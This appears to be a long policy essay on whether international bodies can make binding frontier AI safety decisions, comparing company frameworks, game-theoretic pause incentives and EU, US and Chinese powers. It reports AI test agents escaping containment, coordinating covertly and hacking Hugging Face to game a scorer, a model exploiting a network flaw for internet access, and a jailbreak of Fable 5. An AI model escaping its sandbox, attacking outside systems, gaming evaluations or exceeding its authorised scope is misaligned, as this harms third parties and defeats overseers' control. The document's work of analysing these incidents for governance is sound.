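# Can an international body make binding decisions on frontier AI safety?

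## What an international decision on frontier AI would have to do

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and agents at a given time. An agent is software that carries out tasks for a user with little step-by-step direction. A few companies in a few countries develop these systems, and people use them almost everywhere. The companies largely decide for themselves when to train and release a model, and national governments regulate some of what they do. Since 2025, two United Nations bodies have studied and discussed the risks. A binding decision is one that its addressees have a legal duty to follow. Whether any international body can make such a decision on frontier AI safety became a practical question in the summer of 2026.

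### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke out of their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that stores and shares AI models and datasets. The test consisted of cybersecurity problems, a few of them possibly unsolvable, and OpenAI ran the agents without the safeguards it puts on its public products. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked from 11 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

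Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reported that an autonomous agent system had run the entire attack and had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It could not tell which model powered the agents. It had called in outside forensic specialists and informed law enforcement. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask about its own data. After an internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that the agents were its own, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

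The scale of the incident became public on 26 August, when OpenAI published a 37-page report and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate 91-page one. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents' main purpose was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked in order to fool it. Their review was narrow. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, without pay, and looked mainly at 7 to 13 July. They did not establish when OpenAI first knew what its agents were doing, although the agents had used unauthorised message boards since May.

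American authorities had several ways to respond. A coalition of states wrote to OpenAI in August to demand that it stop the testing that had led to the hack, and Alabama then opened an investigation under its consumer protection law, according to Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley began an inquiry on 9 September. California's attorney general sued on 16 November, and OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI had meanwhile voluntarily slowed its model development.

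There was much less at the international level, where no body had a standing procedure for ordering OpenAI to stop, or for ordering the United States to stop it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), is an AI-generated summary with a notice that it does not represent the organisation's official views. A UN scientific panel analysed the incident in a September brief. The UN Security Council, which can bind states when it finds a threat to international peace, heard briefings on AI from experts and company heads on 23 September.

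Governments were aware of the gap. On 21 September, 22 countries called on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability. The proposal, as reported in dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, is modest because it doesn't mention giving states orders. In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a multilateral framework with independent oversight by next year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

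The July attack is a weaker argument for international authority than its fame suggests, because both companies are American and one country's law covered the attacker, the victim and most of the evidence. A smaller, cross-border incident supports the argument better. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that in September the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on the country's Medicare statistics portal, though a government review found that it had reached no sensitive personal data.

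### Why developers and states take too little care

At the Security Council meeting, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, named two major risks: misuse, including the development of biological weapons, and loss of control. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, also listed concentration of power, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Misuse means using a capable model to cause harm, such as by breaking into a hospital's network or making a pathogen. Loss of control, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines it in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), means that an AI system is acting autonomously and people can't reliably steer it, limit it or shut it down. Borders offer little protection from either risk, because an attacker can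 use a model from abroad, pathogens can spread between countries, and an agent with internet access can reach servers in any country.

Economists call a harm that falls on outsiders an externality. Suppose a precaution costs a developer c and lowers the expected harm to the whole world by H. The developer bears only a share s of that harm, so if it is purely selfish, it takes the precaution only if c < sH. The world as a whole gains whenever c < H. A selfish developer therefore skips precautions whose cost lies between sH and H, even though the world would gain from them.

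Suppose a month of extra containment work costs a developer $30 million and lowers expected harm by $100 million, of which $10 million would have fallen on the developer and $25 million on its home country as a whole. Neither the developer nor its government has a selfish reason to wait. Now suppose $25 million of that cost comes from losing customers to a rival during the delay. If a common rule makes the rival wait too, the cost falls to $5 million and the developer would choose the precaution without being forced to. A rule that covers competitors therefore both requires precautions and makes them less expensive for each developer.

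The argument is weaker where half the harm falls at home, because the home government already has reason enough to act. Liability can also make the developer bear more of the loss. UA.News' *UN Secretary-General Guterres calls for discussing global AI safety rules* reports that Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, supported holding the laboratory accountable when asked about an AI agent hacking a bank in her country. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and a small state may have trouble collecting from a foreign company. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University argues, in a paper reported by Biometric Update, that releasing a sufficiently capable model changes the threat before any offence or reportable incident occurs. Once a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, leave the developer's control, nobody can recall them, so decisions about risks of this kind have to come before release.

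### How international law reaches a company

International law binds states mainly through their own consent. A treaty is a written agreement that generally creates legal duties only for the states that join it. Customary law, which develops from consistent state practice, adds some general duties, including a duty not to knowingly let one's territory be used to harm other states. That duty does not specify when a training run is dangerous enough to breach it, and no agency is charged with applying it.

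Much of what governments have agreed on AI is soft law, meaning declarations, standards and commitments that carry political weight but no legal obligation. The Global Digital Compact, which promises closer cooperation on AI, is an example. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that all 193 UN member states adopted it in 2024. States sign such texts fairly readily because breaking them has no legal consequences.

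A treaty is harder to agree on. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, that critics often call the UN reactive because it addresses an issue only after its members reach sufficient consensus. She considered AI a partial exception because the UN began discussing autonomous weapons as early as 2013. But efforts to negotiate a binding treaty on those weapons recently suffered another setback. If a treaty that fixed the technical details of frontier AI safety moved at that speed, the models it described would be out of use by the time it was agreed.

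States can avoid the delay by delegating authority, which means empowering an international body to make future decisions without a new treaty. They consent once, to the body and its procedure, and its decisions can then bind even governments that dislike them. The Security Council works this way under the UN Charter. Governments are reluctant to delegate authority because they have to accept decisions before knowing what they will be.

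Companies mostly have no direct place in this system. An international duty falls on a state, which passes a law or issues an order to the companies within its reach. European Union law is a regional exception because it can bind companies directly. Even where an AI agent did the damage, the order goes to the company, because it has to go to someone who can obey it. This holds however autonomous the agent was, which is disputed. In The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to saying that an AI had acted on its own, because people had decided to switch off the safeguards. Others quoted in the article saw an unprecedented degree of autonomy in the attack.

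One state's order to one company can have worldwide effects. In June 2026, a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. The directive was binding and had effects in many countries, but it rested on American authority alone.

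### A decision, and things that resemble one

A binding decision legally obliges someone to change what they do. Most of the international activity since July has not done this. METR and Redwood produced an assessment, a judgement of what happened and why. The 22 countries made a recommendation. At the Security Council, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for common standards for measuring what models can do, but a standard describes how to carry out a task and is binding only when a law or contract requires its use. The General Assembly's informal plenary on AI, scheduled for 15 December 2026, may end without producing any text. Each of these can prepare for a binding decision, and a good assessment may change more behaviour than a bad order, but none of them obliges a developer to stop.

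A single decision on frontier AI would also have to apply across countries, companies and kinds of risk. An agency with power only over biological weapons could do nothing about an AI agent that breaks into hospital computer systems, and a rule for one company would not bind its competitors.

### Five requirements

A working decision of this kind needs authority, evidence, a decision rule, checking and consequences.

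Authority is the legal power to give a particular order to a particular party. For frontier AI, an international body would need authority over the developer, the owner of the computers and the developer's competitors. In practice, this means it would need power over the several states that govern them.

The body would also need evidence good enough to act on. In July, that evidence was split between two companies. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events but could not tell whose model was behind them, while OpenAI had the model but had not noticed the attack. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents of lost control during testing and made 27 of them public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese account of NBC's reporting. No court has tested this claim yet. If it is true, a body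 that relied on public disclosures would have seen about a third of the incidents.

A decision rule settles in advance who votes on whether the evidence justifies an order, how large a majority they need, and what happens if they fail to agree. If orders require consensus, the developer's home state can block any order against its own company, but if a majority is enough, other states can overrule the home state, which gives it a good reason never to join. The default matters as much as the vote, because if the body can only forbid things, a deadlock in effect allows the developer to go ahead.

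Verification means that other parties can check whether a company or state keeps to an agreed rule. METR and Redwood had access to OpenAI because OpenAI invited them, and OpenAI chose the dates they could examine. Hawley complained that the reviewers could not query the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity. An international inspector would need a right of entry that holds even when the company objects.

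Finally, refusing to comply with the decision must have consequences. In its suit against OpenAI, California wants a court to order monitoring systems and secure test environments, and it seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. The total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. Severe measures have their own drawbacks, as the 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's models showed. Restrictions can also hinder the wrong people. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, the models' safety filters blocked the work, and it turned to an openly downloadable model.

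All five requirements take time, so the time taken to reach a decision is one measure of how well the whole arrangement works. Counting from 13 July, when the attack's peak ended, OpenAI took seven days to find evidence that the agents were its own. The outside review appeared after 44 days, and the Security Council met after 72. California filed its suit, which only asks for an order, after 126 days.

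### The test case

In this hypothetical case, a developer in country A is training a new model. Partway through, the company tests the model and rates it at the highest level of cyber risk on its own scale, but wants to continue training. Part of the training takes place in a data centre in country B. A rival in country C is about four months behind. People all over the world use the developer's existing products and would use the new one.

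Country A's government can reach the developer, B's can reach the data centre and C's can reach the rival. Everyone else has only users and possible victims. Four months is about 120 days, less time than California took to file its lawsuit, so a slow decision to pause could arrive after the rival has caught up. Someone would have to decide:

1. whether the developer's rating is correct, and who may repeat the tests;
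2. whether training may continue, and under what containment and monitoring;
3. whether the data centre in B may go on supplying computing power in the meantime;
4. whether the rival in C must stop or accept the same conditions when its model reaches the same level;
5. who may use the model inside the company, and whether defenders of hospitals, banks and power grids should get it before the public does;
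6. which other governments learn of the result, and how much technical detail they receive;
7. what happens to a company or a state that refuses;
8. what evidence would end the restriction, and who has the power to lift it.

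## How AI companies decide to train, pause or release a model

In the test case, the developer finds the danger, rates it and wants to carry on. Currently, it would also decide what happens next. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) have each written their own safety framework, a set of rules on when a model counts as dangerous and what the company should do then. Some of these rules overlap with legal duties in California and the European Union, and the rest are voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers those legal duties separately.

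### From a risk category to a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the easiest to follow. It sets two capability thresholds for each kind of severe harm it covers, such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High as the ability to strengthen existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as the ability to open new ones. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

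OpenAI's staff test the model and rate its risk, which determines what safeguards it needs and when. A model rated High needs them before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it. That rule would apply in the test case. It allows training to continue once the safeguards reduce the risk sufficiently, so the decision depends mostly on what counts as sufficient. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can reject. The board can reverse the leadership's decision.

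Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could do severe harm unless the company adds protections. Staff assess the overall risk and explicitly decide whether it is acceptable, a step already in an earlier version (Google DeepMind, 2025). They also write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the model is safe enough for a stated use. An internal governance body must approve it before any broad release, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. On paper, this is a stricter check than OpenAI's, where the safety group only advises. But the newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the governance section thin and found that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

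Anthropic used to work in a similar way. The 2025 text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* tied each capability threshold to a set of required safeguards, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the model met them. Version 3.0 (2026), in force from 24 February, is built around a roadmap of planned safety work and Risk Reports, which are published with some redactions. It also provides for outside review. METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, has reviewed several of the reports, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reviewers can embarrass the company but can't stop a release, because all three companies make the final decision internally.

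### What companies decided in 2026

On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It published that conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and it stopped any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores for the results. The company's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI restarted the large run on 28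 August and confirmed the Critical rating, its highest, on 1 September. On 3 September, 27 days after the first public warning, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations, in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. The Critical rating therefore led to extra controls and a restricted release.

OpenAI was more restrictive with GPT-6 Cyber, which it built to find and exploit security flaws. It released the model, which was rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November, and planned to extend access to all approved members of the same security programme within weeks. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI reported that the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, 588 of them previously unknown. These results support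 giving defenders the model early and keeping it from almost everyone else, but OpenAI alone decided who counted as a defender.

Another stop followed an incident on 20 September, when a model in training used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to get limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, confirmed that it was holding the model back. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before public release.

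Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, dated 31 August, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

AI companies sometimes restrain themselves: no government ordered any of these steps, and some were costly. But each company chose when its own pause ended, and outsiders know its reasons mostly from the company's own account.

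### Thresholds that differ and move

A rating at one company has no fixed equivalent at another. OpenAI rates a model High or Critical, Google DeepMind compares it with its own capability levels, and Anthropic now presents its argument about the model's risk in a report. The rival in country C could therefore train a model as dangerous as the developer's without having to rate it Critical.

Companies can also change their own rules. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The February version of its safety policy dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). By 8 July, the policy had reached version 3.4. Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival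 releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes. In August, OpenAI was rewriting the framework again while its models approached the thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Rewriting a safety policy doesn't always loosen it. OpenAI's August changes extended monitoring to training runs it had previously left out, and a policy written in 2023 could hardly have covered hundreds of agents working together. The clauses about competitors are more troubling because they interact. Under a rule like Anthropic's, a company in second place need not pause because it has no lead, and the leader need only pause until the other catches up. In the test case, the developer would have to pause for about four months at most.

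### The pause as a two-company game

The earlier example of a month's extra containment work shows why a company hesitates to pause alone. The example uses invented numbers and assumes both companies are purely selfish. The work costs $5 million. A company that pauses while its rival continues also loses customers worth $25 million to that rival. A company that continues faces $10 million of expected harm from its own model and exposes everyone else to another $90 million. Each cell gives the developer's result and then the rival's, in millions of dollars.

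| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | −5, −5 | −30, +15 |
| Developer continues | +15, −30 | −10, −10 |

The developer does better by continuing than by pausing, whether the rival pauses (+15 against −5) or continues (−10 against −30). The rival reasons in the same way, so both continue and end at −10, although both would have preferred the −5 they would get if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Outsiders face $180 million of expected harm.

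Whatever the other company does, continuing is worth $20 million more to a company than pausing. It gains $25 million in customers and saves $5 million in work, but loses $10 million through harm. An outside rule changes the choice if the expected penalty for continuing is above $20 million. If an inspector would catch only one violation in four, the fine has to be above $80 million. Such a rule, applied to both companies, leaves each at −$5 million, which is better than without it, so both have a selfish reason to want one. A rule that applies only to the developer leaves it at −$30 million and the rival at +$15 million, and the rival's model still puts others at risk.

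OpenAI paused alone in 2026, which these payoffs do not predict. One explanation is that a two-week pause loses few customers. Another is that the Hugging Face incident raised the harm a company expects from its own accidents, through lawsuits, investigations and lost trust. In the example, pausing alone becomes worthwhile once that harm exceeds $30 million.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offers a more hopeful reason, which he calls a race to the top, where recruits and customers reward a careful company and rivals copy it to compete. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in that practice. This evidence is his own account and makes his company look good, but the mechanism is plausible. In the game, the reward from recruits and customers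 is a bonus for pausing, and it would have to be worth more than $20 million.

Companies also face the same decision with every new model, so each could pause on condition that the others do. To do that, they have to know what the others are doing, and training happens out of sight. To deal with this, Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work and other developers are notified and pause related work, until adequate precautions are in place. The versions they considered range from voluntary participation under public pressure to a legal requirement. However, rivals that agree to hold back products may breach competition law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

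### Joint pledges, from Seoul to the White House

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, to define intolerable risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress and pointed to its Preparedness Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* is an outside comparison of 12 companies' policies. All 12 had provisions on accountability and on updating the policy, but only eight set conditions for halting development. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI set none, though all four had signed the Seoul commitments, which contained no penalty for this omission.

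In his September essay, Amodei tried to make promises easier to check. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators continuous access like an employee's. Companies and governments in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of development, and the United States would seek coordination with China and other authoritarian states. By "pacing" he meant taking enough time to make models safe, and he ruled out a halt to training. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, as Outlook India reported in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

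The two companies kept that promise to different degrees. Since October, six METR employees have had Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. METR can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions on matters such as customer data and model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including the biosafety organisation SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

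OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they get access to unreleased models, source code, training data and staff as each evaluation requires. Apollo has six people inside the company for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential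 information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

OpenAI also presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord on 29 September. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and has no legal force. All six companies are American, so if country C in the test case were China, the rival would not have made even a voluntary commitment under the Accord.

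### Should companies keep the decision?

The best argument for letting AI companies govern themselves is that nobody else knows enough. OpenAI published its warning about Astra within a day of reaching its conclusion, and its engineers can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家. No outside authority can act nearly that fast. Outsiders struggle even when they are given access. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, admitted that they lacked good ways to understand what many agents were doing together, Mother Jones reports. They had handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or overconfident. Anthropic also says it can't publish everything, because some of the information would help attackers.

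But speed helps only if a company has noticed the problem, and OpenAI's agents had used unauthorised message boards for about two months before the July attack. Companies can also share their knowledge with outsiders, as Anthropic does with METR, which has desks at the company. Their conflict of interest is harder to remove. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, but objects that Amodei's own company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown designed by the leading companies could protect their lead as well as the public. The companies' knowledge is a good reason to let them act first in an emergency, but it does little to justify letting them decide when the emergency is over.

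The companies no longer defend self-governance as sufficient. OpenAI argued in September that global standards would help solve collective action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. In November, Anthropic's Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and pace frontier development as a whole. He still called a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the most powerful systems first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him arguing for voluntary steps in the meantime because legislation is slow and AI is advancing quickly.

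## What national and European Union authorities can order

Some of the legislation that Amodei called slow is already in force. The European Union, China and several American states have laws covering developers of advanced models, and the US government has used an older export law. The authorities' powers vary widely. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), can have a model taken off the market, while the UK's testers need the developer's permission to examine one.

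| Authority | Demand information | Test a model | Delay or restrict it | Fine the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Office, under the AI Act | Yes (Article 91) | Yes (Article 92) | Restrict, withdraw or recall (Article 93) | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) |
| US federal government | By agreement (Executive Order 14409, section 3) | By agreement (same section) | Export licences (Export Control Reform Act, 50 USC 4817) | For breaking export rules (50 USC 4819) |
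| California: Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | Incident reports and risk summaries (Business and Professions Code, 22757.10 onwards) | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 (General Business Law, Article 44-B) | Incident reports within 72 hours | No | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| China: Cyberspace Administration, under the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI | Yes (Article 19) | Security assessment for public services (Article 17) | Suspend a service (Article 21) or block a foreign one (Article 20) | Under the cybersecurity and data laws (Article 21) |
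| UK: AI Security Institute | By agreement | By agreement | No | No |

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act binds companies directly in all 27 member states. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, apply to those with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. A cluster of chips doing a billion billion of these per second would pass that threshold in about 116 days. The developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission, though it may argue that its model isn't capable enough to belong to the class. Under Article 55, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

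The AI Office can start by asking for documents. If they are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Office can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 93 calls these measures requests, but a company that ignores one can be fined. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. In the earlier two-company example, an expected penalty above $20 million made a pause worthwhile. A fine near the maximum would therefore deter a company even if the Office caught only one violation in ten.

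These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

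*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Among other questions, the office asked whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

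The companies may have a defence, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the Hugging Face attack happened during a test. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the Commission told Soares (2026) that a developer's duties run from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market.

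In the test case, the AI Office could act during training under the broader view but would have to wait for an escape under the narrower one. The broader view is harder to defend for a model the company never intends to sell, because the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market or puts a system into service. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation.

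The reporting duty has also proved weak in practice. Soares reports that Brussels admitted OpenAI had not filed a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a platform for software developers. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out another weakness, that a company can shut down the offending model and carry on with a different one. He suggested that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until its developer fixes the safety problem. As of early December, the AI Office's only known enforcement steps against frontier developers were requests for information.

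### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In the United States, the federal arrangement for testing frontier models is voluntary. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) makes the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to make them "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. But section 5 preserves the agencies' existing powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days after Trump signed the order.

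Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's side as told by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused.

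The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic cut off all its customers because it could not tell Americans from foreigners in real time.

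Anthropic spent the next two weeks working with the government. It trained a new classifier (an automatic filter) that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June, the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. According to Tech Policy Press, its letter exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's from the licence requirement. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to help with testing, and computing power. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the two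 weeks were spent ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

The evidence for the order is hard to judge. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, the order did little to limit attackers, though Anthropic had an interest in reaching this finding. Under Secretary Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress that the letter was based on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that a different part of the department handles assessments, according to S&P Global.

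The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs an export licence and takes effect without public consultation. According to Just Security, the department had sent such letters fairly regularly about chip sales to China. This was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

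Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether using a model over the internet is an export. American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who sends a question to Fable 5 and reads the answer never receives its weights or source code. The government could reply that users can copy some of the model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. According to the essay, this argument is unconvincing because the same rules exclude compiled software, even though people can recover source code from it with effort. The letter also cited a regulation on military intelligence users from certain countries, although the order covered every foreign national.

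A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order partly on these grounds. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

Commerce acted three days after the models' release, far faster than any treaty body could. But it had no published threshold, and nobody else could predict which models it would restrict. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to models with comparable cyber capabilities, and that the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic in a separate dispute. He argues that Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, as long as a law makes the process transparent and fair.

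### American state laws

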